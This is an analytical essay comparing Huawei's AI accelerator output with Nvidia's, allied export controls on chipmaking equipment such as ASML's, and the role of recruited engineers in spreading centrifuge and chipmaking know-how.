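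A bigger reason is that Huawei was using foreign parts, which an estimate of what SMIC could make would miss. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that TSMC made for a customer secretly buying on Huawei's behalf, while CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* puts the figure at more than 2 million. Each 910C accelerator uses two dies, so 2.9 million are enough for about 1.45 million accelerators. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that the TSMC dies are equivalent to roughly 1 million Nvidia H100s, an accelerator that first shipped in 2022.

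Huawei also had foreign HBM. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the stacks directly. The US government announced its controls in December 2024, a month before they took effect, which let China acquire 7 million of the Samsung stacks, more than half its total stockpile, in that month.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of 1.5 million accelerators for the year includes 750,000 950PRs without HBM, 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled memory, and 80,000 950DTs with smuggled memory. Only the remaining 240,000 accelerators, also 950DTs, use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because it infers them from unusually high revenue at two memory distributors.

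Each 950DT needs four HBM stacks, so with 20% of packages failing, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips requires about 1.2 million stacks. That is well below the 2 million that Patel and colleagues expected from CXMT, so the figure doesn't confirm their forecast for Chinese HBM. The two estimates of chip output are close partly because Huawei changed the chip.

The White House figure may come from counting processors alone. Morgan Stanley forecasts 18,000 wafers a month at a 70% yield in 2027, enough for 5.9 million 910Cs if memory were unlimited. The people quoting these numbers also had policies to defend. Kessler was answering lawmakers' worries about China's progress, while the White House estimate helped justify selling H200s to China. McGuire and the House committee opposed those sales, and Patel and colleagues want tighter HBM controls.

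Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Wu's summary of a Financial Times report, *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026*. As a rough check, $12 billion divided by 1.5 million accelerators is $8,000 each, while Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT. Either most Ascends sell for much less than $20,000, or Huawei will sell fewer than 1.5 million.

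Huawei's public statements do not settle the question. In September 2026 the company admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). It also brought forward the training version of its next accelerator, the 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027 (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026), but a new design does not increase the supply of HBM. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, says Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026), but US and Chinese restrictions have kept many of Nvidia's chips out of that market.

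### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, about four times Huawei's 1.5 million. To adjust for performance, it divides each chip's peak calculation speed by that of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100, and its 910C as about 0.8. By this measure, Huawei's output for the year is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Nvidia would match Huawei's annual output in two weeks.

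Huawei's share is just under 4%, and the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range is 6%. McGuire's high case for 2026, with 2 million accelerators, also gives about 4%. The disagreement over how many Ascends exist matters less than it seems, because even doubling Huawei's output would leave it below a tenth of Nvidia's.

These comparisons use the manufacturers' specifications, which probably overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that the 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100. Software is part of the problem. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascends but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia.

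### Where the analogy with enrichment fails

A breakout estimate has a natural end point, enough enriched uranium for one bomb. Chip production has no equivalent, but an analyst could choose a threshold, such as a training cluster with the computing power of 100,000 H100s. At Epoch AI's estimated rate for 2026, Huawei would produce that much computing power in about six weeks, or in ten months using only Chinese HBM. But McGuire reports that the computing power used for a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If that growth continues and training runs take the same amount of time, the threshold would rise to about 420,000 H100s a year later.

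Chips also lose value over time, unlike enriched uranium. The Ascend dies that TSMC made were already about four years behind the best American chips when RAND assessed them in 2025. A developer can keep using old chips as long as they work and the electricity is affordable, but those chips make up a smaller share of the world's computing power every year.

The mathematics also differs, because separative work adds up across centrifuges, while chip output is limited by the scarcest part. A state with poor centrifuges can shorten its breakout with each one it adds. In the worked example for chips, however, SMIC makes enough dies for 733,000 more accelerators than CXMT can supply with memory, so improving SMIC's yield would only add to the surplus of dies. Huawei can substitute one part for another to some extent, as the 950PR shows, but it gives up performance.

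Even for finished accelerators, no single unit works as well as the SWU does for enrichment. The 950PR and 950DT contain the same processor dies and count as the same number of H100s, but the 950DT reads its memory two and a half times as fast. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output of accelerators with Chinese HBM at about 0.5% of Nvidia's output by calculation speed and 1.4% by memory bandwidth.

### Time to a share of a rival's computing power

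A more useful measure would be how long a country needs to reach a stated share of a rival's computing power. Suppose its yearly output is now a share r of the rival's, and the target share is R. If its output grows by a factor of a each year and the rival's by a factor of b, the time in years is

T = ln(R/r) ÷ ln(a/b)

Huawei's share is about 3.8%. If its output tripled every year while Nvidia's doubled, its share would reach 10% in about 2.4 years. If both doubled, its share would stay at about 3.8% even as its output grew. These growth rates are illustrative, but the formula accounts for Nvidia's growth, which a count of Ascends does not.

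A country's available computing power depends on more than its yearly chip output. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, without adjusting for performance. Patel and colleagues count only about 1.3 million Ascends from 2024 and 2025, so most of China's accelerators must have come from other suppliers.

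McGuire considers total computing power the best single measure of a country's AI hardware production. CSIS thinks the decisive question is whether China can concentrate enough of it in one place. For training a frontier model, CSIS has the better argument, because a million accelerators spread among dozens of companies may not give any of them a competitive cluster. Total computing power matters more for how many people and businesses can use AI.

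Imports could change either measure faster than SMIC or CXMT can. McGuire calculated the effect of Nvidia selling China 3 million H200s in 2026. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so those sales would provide more than three times as much computing power as all the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that year.

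## TSMC in Taiwan and chokepoints in states without nuclear weapons

Nvidia makes far more accelerators than Huawei largely because TSMC produces Nvidia's processors and US rules forbid it to produce Huawei's. Nearly all of TSMC's most advanced fabs are in Taiwan, which China claims. ASML is Dutch, and two of the three HBM suppliers are South Korean. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea have no nuclear weapons and rely on the United States for much of their security. Most of the world's enrichment capacity, by contrast, belongs to countries that have nuclear weapons.

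### TSMC's lead and its fabs abroad

TSMC took a record 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). 蘇 (2026), in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, attributes SMIC's growth partly to early orders for PC parts and a shortage of memory chips. These revenue shares cover chips of every generation, so they are a poor measure of the leading edge, where SMIC is far behind Samsung. Estimates of TSMC's share of the most advanced chips are usually around 90%.

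Samsung and Intel are closer to TSMC in technology than in sales. All three started making 2 nm-class chips in 2025, and Samsung had begun 3 nm production before TSMC did. TSMC's advantage is making such chips in huge numbers with good yields. Its quarterly revenue of about $40.2 billion was 12 times that of Samsung's contract chipmaking business, and Intel still mostly makes its own processors. A customer that lost access to TSMC could find another leading-edge supplier, but not one with enough capacity.

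TSMC has started to move some production abroad. Its first fab in Arizona has made 4 nm chips since late 2024, and a second is due to start 3 nm production in 2027. The company expects Arizona to have about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and below once it has built all its planned fabs there. The Arizona fab produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators in October 2025, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. In Japan, TSMC's fab in Kumamoto makes much older types of chip, from 12 to 28 nm. The company told the Japanese government in February 2026 that it planned to make 3 nm chips at a second fab there. At the end of 2026, TSMC still makes 3 nm and 2 nm chips only in Taiwan.

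### Who controls uranium enrichment

Four companies do almost all of the world's commercial enrichment. The shares below are approximate and are based on World Nuclear Association capacity figures for 2022. CNNC has been adding centrifuges since then, so its share is probably higher now.

| Company | Share of capacity | Where it enriches |
|---|---|---|
| Rosatom | 44% | Russia |
| Urenco | 29% | United Kingdom, Netherlands, Germany, United States |
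| CNNC | 14% | China |
| Orano | 12% | France |

Nuclear powers generally control enrichment. Urenco is the exception, because it has large plants in two states without nuclear weapons, at Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German utilities own the rest. Under a treaty signed in 1970, the British, Dutch and German governments supervise it together.

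The United States has less control over enrichment than over advanced chips. Russia supplied about a quarter of the enrichment for American reactors before Congress banned imports of Russian uranium in 2024. But the law allowed waivers until 2028 because American utilities could not replace all of the Russian supply at once.

Washington and Moscow mostly agreed on who else should get enrichment technology, even during the Cold War. Both had the bomb and did not want others to get it, so restricting sales protected an advantage they already held. The Dutch government, by contrast, gives up sales of ASML's machines mainly to preserve an American lead over China. It has security reasons of its own, but the policy costs it money.

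### How Washington obtained Dutch limits on ASML

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. US officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. But American law at the time covered a foreign machine only if more than 25% of its value came from American parts, and this machine was below that threshold, so they had to persuade the Dutch. When Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, American officials gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The licence expired around then, and the Dutch government did not renew it.

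Restricting the older immersion DUV machines took longer. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of its own chipmaking equipment to advanced Chinese fabs and barred Americans from working in them without a licence. Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell their machines. In January 2023 their governments agreed to add controls, but the Dutch rules did not take effect until September. Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, political scientists at Dartmouth, write in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) that Chinese firms used such gaps to stockpile machines.

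In October 2023 the United States dropped its 25% threshold for American content in advanced lithography machines, so even a tiny amount could bring a machine under US law. The new rule covered some immersion models that Dutch rules did not. A year later, the Dutch government added those models to its own licensing system, which at least meant ASML applied to The Hague instead of Washington.

Accounts differ on why the Dutch agreed. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that they agreed only "under significant duress", with American legal threats as "hammers in the background". Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, credits persistent diplomacy, long technical consultations and the goodwill Washington had earned by working with Europe on sanctions against Russia. Both explanations can be true, because the Dutch could know about the threat without diplomats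 mentioning it. Dutch and Japanese rules still differed from American ones. Kilcrease notes, for example, that the Netherlands and Japan never stopped their own citizens from working in advanced Chinese fabs.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would write the threat into law. It would give countries such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies. Manufacturing Dive identifies the legal tool as the Foreign Direct Product Rule, on which Washington already bases its claim over foreign-made chips. The bill singles out five Chinese chipmakers, CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and Yangtze Memory, according to MeriTalk.

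The March draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would also require U.S. agencies to extend country-wide controls to all American-made equipment of the covered types. This partly addresses a foreign complaint, since ASML would not lose business that its American counterparts could keep. But the draft also requires the agencies to publish new rules every year, so a foreign government that matched the American list once would have to keep updating its own.

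Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* describes the target as "chokepoint" equipment that adversaries cannot build themselves. That description clearly fits EUV machines, which ASML already does not sell to China, but it fits immersion machines less well now that Aishengna has started making them.

ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, or around €9 billion (Sterling, *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*). Not all of that comes from immersion machines. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argues that limits on sales would only make Chinese rivals develop their own machines faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Sanne van der Lugt of the Leiden Asia Centre thinks American controls have already "created a business case for Chinese lithography".

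The Dutch foreign ministry told Politico in November that measures reaching beyond US borders were "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act as Dutch Parliament rallies* (The Hague Insider, 2026) describes the government's position as one of its strongest warnings yet to Washington and says that parliament supports ASML. The Chinese government had already denounced the MATCH Act in July, when members of Congress moved to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

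The opposition has changed the bill somewhat but has not stopped it. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip measures to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and that negotiators had softened the rules on servicing. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, but would not face an outright ban. The MATCH Act is not yet law, but it now has a good chance of passing because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

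A licence requirement may be nearly as strict as a ban or hardly a restriction at all, depending on how many licences Washington grants. It would also give American officials something to trade in talks with China. The Dutch would then bear the cost of a control that Washington could lift in exchange for a Chinese concession to the United States.

### Taiwanese and Korean decisions

Taiwan's government restricts what TSMC may build abroad, which puts the government at odds with the United States as well as with China. Officials said in late 2025 that the company's overseas fabs would have to stay two generations behind its best process in Taiwan. A 4 nm fab in Arizona meets that standard while TSMC makes 2 nm chips at home. The 3 nm production planned there for 2027 would meet it only if TSMC had moved to a newer generation in Taiwan by then.

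Many Taiwanese see the fabs as a "silicon shield" because other countries would help defend the island to protect their supply of chips. American officials see having so much chipmaking in Taiwan as a danger. In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, proposed that half of the chips Americans use be made in the United States. Taiwan rejected the idea, but in a January 2026 trade agreement its companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States. Taiwan has been more willing to help with export controls on China. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of companies that Taiwanese firms need a permit to export to.

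The controls are difficult for South Korea because Samsung and SK Hynix had already built large memory fabs in China. The chairman of SK Hynix said of losing the Chinese market, "We won't be able to recover." When Washington restricted chipmaking equipment in 2022, it gave both companies waivers to keep supplying these fabs and later made the waivers indefinite. TSMC received similar treatment for its Chinese fab. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Biden administration put coalition unity ahead of the embargo's effectiveness.

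At the end of 2025, the Trump administration replaced Samsung's and SK Hynix's indefinite waivers for their fabs in China with licences that they must renew each year. It said it would let the companies run their existing fabs but not expand them or upgrade their technology. Annual renewal gives Washington more control over the companies than a permanent ban would, because a company that has already lost its Chinese fab has nothing left there to protect.

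South Korea and Taiwan also gave way to American pressure over plutonium in the 1970s and 1980s. But shutting a hot cell cost Taiwan little money, and no industry relied on the reprocessing plant that South Korea cancelled. Chips, by contrast, are the largest export of both economies.

### Rare earths and Nexperia

China can retaliate against US allies that join the controls. In 2025 it imposed rare earth restrictions in response to an American rule of 29 September, which extended restrictions on listed Chinese companies to their foreign affiliates. The two governments suspended both measures after talks in Busan, South Korea.

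Camba thinks China can use rare earths as a weapon only once, because high prices and the fear of being cut off bring new suppliers into the market. Japan found other sources after a dispute with China in 2010, and Western countries already have the refining technology. But Camba doesn't expect new mines and refineries to make a major difference until the early 2030s, and dysprosium and terbium, two of the heavy rare earths, will take longer to replace. China's threat also worked in 2025, when Washington suspended the affiliate rule in return for relief. If China's leverage lasts another five years, it could cover much of the period when chip controls matter most.

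China has also threatened American allies. Lind and Mastanduno report that it told South Korean companies they would lose access to Chinese rare earths if they sold equipment containing those materials to American military contractors.

The dispute over Nexperia began the day after the affiliate rule came out. Nexperia is a Dutch maker of simple, cheap chips, and its Chinese parent company, Wingtech, was on the American list. On 30 September the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of the company's major decisions, saying it feared that Wingtech would move production and know-how out of Europe. Dutch officials denied acting for Washington, but court records show that American officials had told them in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to escape US restrictions.

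China answered by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, where workers packaged about 70% of the chips the company made in Europe. Carmakers in several countries soon ran short of chips, and Honda cut production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025, after China began to allow some exports again, but the European and Chinese parts of the company kept fighting in court.

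Nexperia's chips cost a few cents each, and other companies make similar ones. They became a chokepoint for a few weeks because carmakers need time to test and approve a replacement. This kind of chokepoint is wide and short-lived, unlike ASML's, but it hurt the Dutch government's position within weeks. Enrichment has no close parallel, because a power station usually has fuel for a year or more in its reactor and can order the next load from another supplier.

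### What the record of CoCom suggests

Western governments tried something similar against the Soviet Union. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met regularly in Paris to decide which military and dual-use technologies its members should not sell to the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty, partly because some members preferred not to publicize what they were doing.

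Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from it. Controls tend to spread to more products over time, which makes them harder to enforce. The target finds ways around them. And pressing allies to comply damages the alliance.

The best-known breach combined all three problems. Toshiba, a Japanese company, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian one, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but agreed after learning that French firms were already selling similar machines. France later said that its machines had been only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom did not work very well anyway. The United States had also weakened the rules. By the 1970s CoCom members were requesting thousands of exceptions a year, and one that the Nixon administration granted probably helped the Soviet Union make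 its missiles more accurate.

CoCom's worst crisis came when Washington tried to bind foreign companies directly. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the Reagan administration imposed sanctions that also covered European firms working on a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, Britain's prime minister, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and honour their contracts. Washington withdrew the sanctions in November 1982.

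CoCom's effect is hard to judge. The Pentagon's export control chief estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet theft and smuggling had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviets' main obstacle was their own economy, which could obtain foreign technology but struggled to spread it or improve on it.

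They expect controls on China to work less well than CoCom's controls on the Soviet bloc, for several reasons. Trade with the Soviet bloc was never more than a tenth of CoCom members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Soviet army threatened Western Europe directly, but China does not threaten the Netherlands. Chinese companies are also much better than Soviet ones were at learning from what they obtain. And Washington now negotiates with one government at a time, which creates delays that CoCom's joint decisions avoided.

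Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Lind and Mastanduno credit SMIC with making 5 nm chips, but its best process falls short of that. CoCom also had to control many products with many sellers. In the 1980s the Pentagon was still trying to control personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. If one company refused to sell a Soviet buyer a milling machine, the buyer could try another. Only ASML sells EUV machines, so a Chinese chipmaker it refuses has no other seller to try. EUV machines are also far too large and too dependent on regular service for anyone to sell secretly.

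The CoCom record is a better guide to the dispute over immersion lithography machines. China already has hundreds of them, a domestic supplier has appeared, and the dispute is increasingly about maintenance. As with the growth of CoCom's lists, each new restriction covers slightly less important equipment than the last but burdens the allies about as much.

### Enforceable, or fragile?

Supporters of the controls have good evidence that allies' dependence on the United States makes the controls enforceable. ASML has not shipped a single EUV machine to China, although China would have paid a very high price for one. The Dutch government was less able to refuse Washington in 2023 than European governments were in 1982, because it relies on American forces to deter Russia and ASML's light source comes from the United States. Washington could not have put the same pressure on Moscow or Beijing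 over enrichment. Camba expects chip controls to last but says they depend on allied coordination and American leadership.

However, the countries that host the chokepoints bear much of the cost, and American policy keeps changing. Chatham House says Washington loosened its own limits on Nvidia's H200 while Congress was trying to tighten the rules, leaving the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan. A Dutch minister will find it much harder to defend giving up ASML's sales to keep advanced chips out of China if an American company is selling such chips there with Washington's approval. One of the other bills attached to the defence bill would help by stopping sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal reports that Washington still allows H200 sales case by case.

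Dependence on the United States has been enough to secure limits on one or two critical machines, but it probably won't be enough for a list that grows every year. Open defiance like that of 1982 seems unlikely while the Netherlands needs American protection. Slower enforcement is more likely, as are efforts by ASML's suppliers to redesign their products without American parts. American satellite makers lost business this way. Lind and Mastanduno report that the American makers' share of the world market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005 under strict export rules.

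China could blockade Taiwan or try to seize it, and no agreement among allies can remove that risk. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy. Natural gas generates much of its electricity, and the island stores less than two weeks' worth, so a blockade might force its fabs to stop long before any attack on them.

Seizing TSMC's fabs would not give China the company's abilities, because the fabs need spare parts, chemicals and engineers from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and ASML can reportedly disable its machines remotely. But China could still gain relative to its rivals if they lost their supply of chips. If a blockade cut Nvidia's output by nine-tenths while SMIC kept making chips for Huawei at the same rate, Huawei's output would rise from under 4% of Nvidia's to about 38%, based on Epoch AI's estimates for 2026.

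No single blockade could cut off the supply of enriched uranium, because enrichment plants are spread over at least seven countries and governments can store enriched uranium for decades.

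## Engineers who carried the know-how

If China captured TSMC's fabs, it would still lack many of the engineers who know how to run them. Part of their skill is tacit knowledge, learned by practice and hard to pass on in documents. Engineers take it with them when they change jobs or countries, and export rules written for machines do little to stop that. Centrifuge technology and advanced chipmaking have both spread partly in this way.

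### Can a country forget how to build the bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. If all design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, the weapons would, in an important but qualified sense, be uninvented. Physics textbooks would survive, but a state that wanted a bomb would have to repeat much of the original invention.

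Mackenzie and Spinardi draw their evidence largely from countries that tried to copy a bomb. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their argument, they recall that the Manhattan Project's physicists expected design to be the easy part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too simple. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. In June 1945 one of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original.

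The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the country also had to build a plutonium industry after a devastating war. Dennis describes a cleaner test in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal. When the United States set up a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to all of Los Alamos's written knowledge, but their first two tests failed. One didn't bring down the tower that held the device. Livermore was also trying new designs and materials, so inexperience was not the only reason for the failures.

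Dennis thinks a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme. It makes early failures more common, raises costs and causes delays that give other governments time to respond. Tacit knowledge can also be built into equipment. Biology laboratories once needed a technician with "golden hands" to copy DNA by the polymerase chain reaction, but now they buy a machine that does it. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude bomb fairly quickly.

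In enrichment, the strongest objection to the importance of experienced recruits is Kemp's count of unaided programmes, in which small teams taught themselves the necessary skills in about two years. A recruit could save such a team two years at most on a basic centrifuge. Recruits matter more to countries that could not have succeeded alone, or for technologies that take decades to develop.

### What Zippe remembered

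The Soviet Union took the Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe prisoner in 1945. The following year he joined a group of captured German and Austrian specialists working on the gas centrifuge. The group had about 60 experts, according to The Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*, a repost of a 2004 New York Times article. A prisoner who had worked with the group later told the CIA that one of his German colleagues doubted the centrifuge would ever work on an industrial scale.

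The group succeeded through a few mechanical improvements that needed no special materials. Kemp's history of the centrifuge, which *Zippe's Centrifuges* summarises, traces most of the engineering behind these improvements to around 1900. The Manhattan Project could therefore have built a working centrifuge but didn't, perhaps because only one laboratory, run by Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia, was working on the problem. Beams's laboratory missed the solution, even though in 1941 its centrifuge budget was nearly four times what the project spent on gaseous diffusion.

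The Soviet authorities released Zippe in 1956 but did not let him take any notes or reports. "I had it in my head," he told the Times. At a conference in Amsterdam in 1957, he learned that Western researchers were far behind, and he briefed American officials in Washington that year. Between 1958 and 1960, he rebuilt the Soviet machine at Beams's university.

Zippe carried no documents, so any time he saved came from what he remembered. The Soviet group had taken about seven years, from 1946 to 1953, and Zippe needed about two in a small laboratory. Some of that difference would have come from just knowing that the machine could work.

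In a 1964 study, later published by the National Security Archive, the contractor Union Carbide estimated how long countries would need to build a centrifuge plant. It thought a highly industrial country would need eight years by itself, or five with some technical knowledge of American work. A country with limited industry would need nine years, or seven with that knowledge. A non-industrial country could not do it alone, but might in about nine years with the same knowledge, foreign advisers and imported equipment. By these estimates, know-how would save a highly industrial country three years and a country with limited industry two.

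Nuclear Engineering International reports a much higher estimate, that German scientists may have sped up the Soviet nuclear weapons effort by five to ten years. This estimate covers their work on all kinds of nuclear technology. It can't measure the centrifuge's contribution to the first Soviet bomb, which used plutonium and exploded in 1949, four years before the centrifuge succeeded.

### Khan's contacts and Iraq's German advisers

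A.Q. Khan took documents, and he left for Pakistan in 1975 with information on several centrifuge designs. In the early 1970s he worked for FDO, a laboratory that did contract work for UCN, the Dutch partner in Urenco. He got access to classified centrifuge designs while working at UCN in 1974. A veteran of the programme told Nuclear Engineering International that Khan saw so much because UCN was in a hurry to set up a German machine in the Netherlands.

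Montgomery notes that the drawings lacked the reasoning behind the design, and Khan could not supply it because he had not designed these centrifuges. But he had contacts in Europe, and his organisation used secret buying networks to get equipment that Pakistan could not make. The National Security Archive concludes that espionage alone would not have given Pakistan a nuclear capability.

Sources disagree about how many years Khan saved Pakistan. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) says his smuggling network greatly advanced the country's effort, since Pakistan had almost no industrial capabilities of its own. Kemp's comparison with unaided programmes, however, suggests that the stolen drawings slowed Pakistan down. Both could be right, since Khan's contacts may have saved years that Pakistan then lost by using the drawings. The simpler machine Pakistan had planned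 would have needed fewer foreign parts, so the value of the contacts also depends on the choice of design.

According to news reports that Dennis cites with some caution, China gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. Dennis thinks this did very little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb, because its engineers still had to learn how to build one.

At least two experts from MAN Technologie, a German company that worked with Urenco, helped Iraq with its centrifuges in the late 1980s. They supplied blueprints for an early German machine and a nearly complete set for a far more advanced one. Iraq built and tested only a modified version of an old design before the Gulf War. It also turned down Khan's offer of help because it feared a sting operation, according to Physics Today.

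There is no published figure for how many years the Germans saved Iraq. If Iraq resembled Union Carbide's countries with limited industry, knowledge alone would have saved it about two years. Advisers who could examine a failed part and suggest a remedy probably saved the struggling programme more time than that. Even with their help, Iraq did not plan to have a group of 500 centrifuges running until 1996.

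Libya's centrifuge programme shows how little an expert can do without capable colleagues. A European specialist helped the programme in the 1980s, long before Libya bought anything from Khan, but it failed to produce a working machine.

### Liang Mong-song at Samsung and SMIC

The best-known engineer to carry chipmaking skills between companies is Liang Mong-song, who spent 17 years at TSMC and became one of its senior research directors. Liang left in 2009, taught at a South Korean university with close ties to Samsung, and joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued, and an analysis it commissioned for the case found that Samsung's successive processes had grown steadily more like TSMC's. In early 2015 Samsung began mass-producing 14 nm chips, some months ahead of TSMC's comparable 16 nm process.

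Liang moved to SMIC as co-chief executive in October 2017. SMIC was struggling with 28 nm chips, but it started volume production at 14 nm about two years later. In a resignation letter in December 2020, Liang wrote that a team of more than 2,000 engineers had developed every generation from 28 nm to 7 nm in about three years, a job that would normally take ten or more. By his account, the team would have saved at least seven years, far more than Union Carbide's estimate for centrifuges.

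The claim probably gives Liang too much credit. He wrote the letter during a dispute with SMIC's board, and he stayed at the company afterwards. SMIC had not yet shipped a 7 nm chip. It also had TSMC's example to follow and could still buy most of the foreign machines it needed, which contained much of their makers' know-how. Liang supplied judgement about how to use them. SMIC's progress has been slower since the United States and its allies restricted the machines, although Liang still works there.

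Court cases over memory chips have included more evidence of copied documents. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for leaking 18 nm DRAM technology to CXMT. Prosecutors said the manager had also recruited other engineers from Samsung. In a related case that December, they accused a former Samsung researcher of copying hundreds of production steps into a notebook.

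A list like that tells a new factory which steps to carry out and in what order. Engineers still have to adjust each step to their own machines, and a company can do this sooner if it gets experienced engineers along with the list. CXMT was only a few months old when it began hiring, so it had no experienced DRAM engineers of its own. It's hard to say how many years the leak saved, because CXMT also bought foreign equipment and had heavy state support.

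### ASML's former engineers in Shenzhen

China began an aggressive campaign in 2019 to recruit chip specialists working abroad. It offered signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home, according to government documents reviewed by Reuters. Recruiters for the EUV project looked especially for recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers, who had sensitive knowledge and fewer professional ties to hold them back. One ASML veteran received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the compound he recognised former colleagues, who were also using aliases.

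Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that reverse-engineering ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without these veterans. Their claim seems plausible, even though they are anonymous. A dismantled machine shows what its parts look like, but someone who worked on it also remembers which designs failed and how engineers adjusted the one that worked.

Commercial EUV development took nine to eleven years to reach the stage of ASML's demonstration machines, and China reached a similar stage in about six. The difference of three to five years is a rough upper limit on the time the veteran engineers have saved China so far, because China also had salvaged parts and decades of published research.

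### Why lithography needs more than a few recruits

The American centrifuge team that followed up Zippe's work had at most 15 people and learned to make every component itself. One person could understand the whole machine. The Chinese EUV project employs thousands of engineers, and the machine they are copying combines the skills of several companies. ASML knows how to make the parts work together, but the mirrors come from Zeiss, so an ASML engineer may know exactly how good a mirror must be but not how to polish one.

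The project's uneven progress fits this explanation. Its recruits include Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, whose team at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. But the optics are still the prototype's weak point, and the Changchun institute working on them has advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates, which suggests it still lacks the researchers it needs.

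The more specialities a project needs, the less likely it is to find recruits for all of them. If it has an 80% chance of finding a good recruit in each field, its chance of covering two fields is 64%, and its chance of covering ten is 11%. A project can survive a gap by having its own engineers learn the missing skill, but they will learn it at a pace closer to that of the original inventors.

Secrecy may slow that learning. Huawei keeps its chip teams apart, so most do not know what the others are working on, and staff on some teams sleep on site during the week. This secrecy makes leaks less likely, but it also makes it harder for engineers to find colleagues who have already solved the same problem. In lithography, many problems arise where one team's part meets another's.

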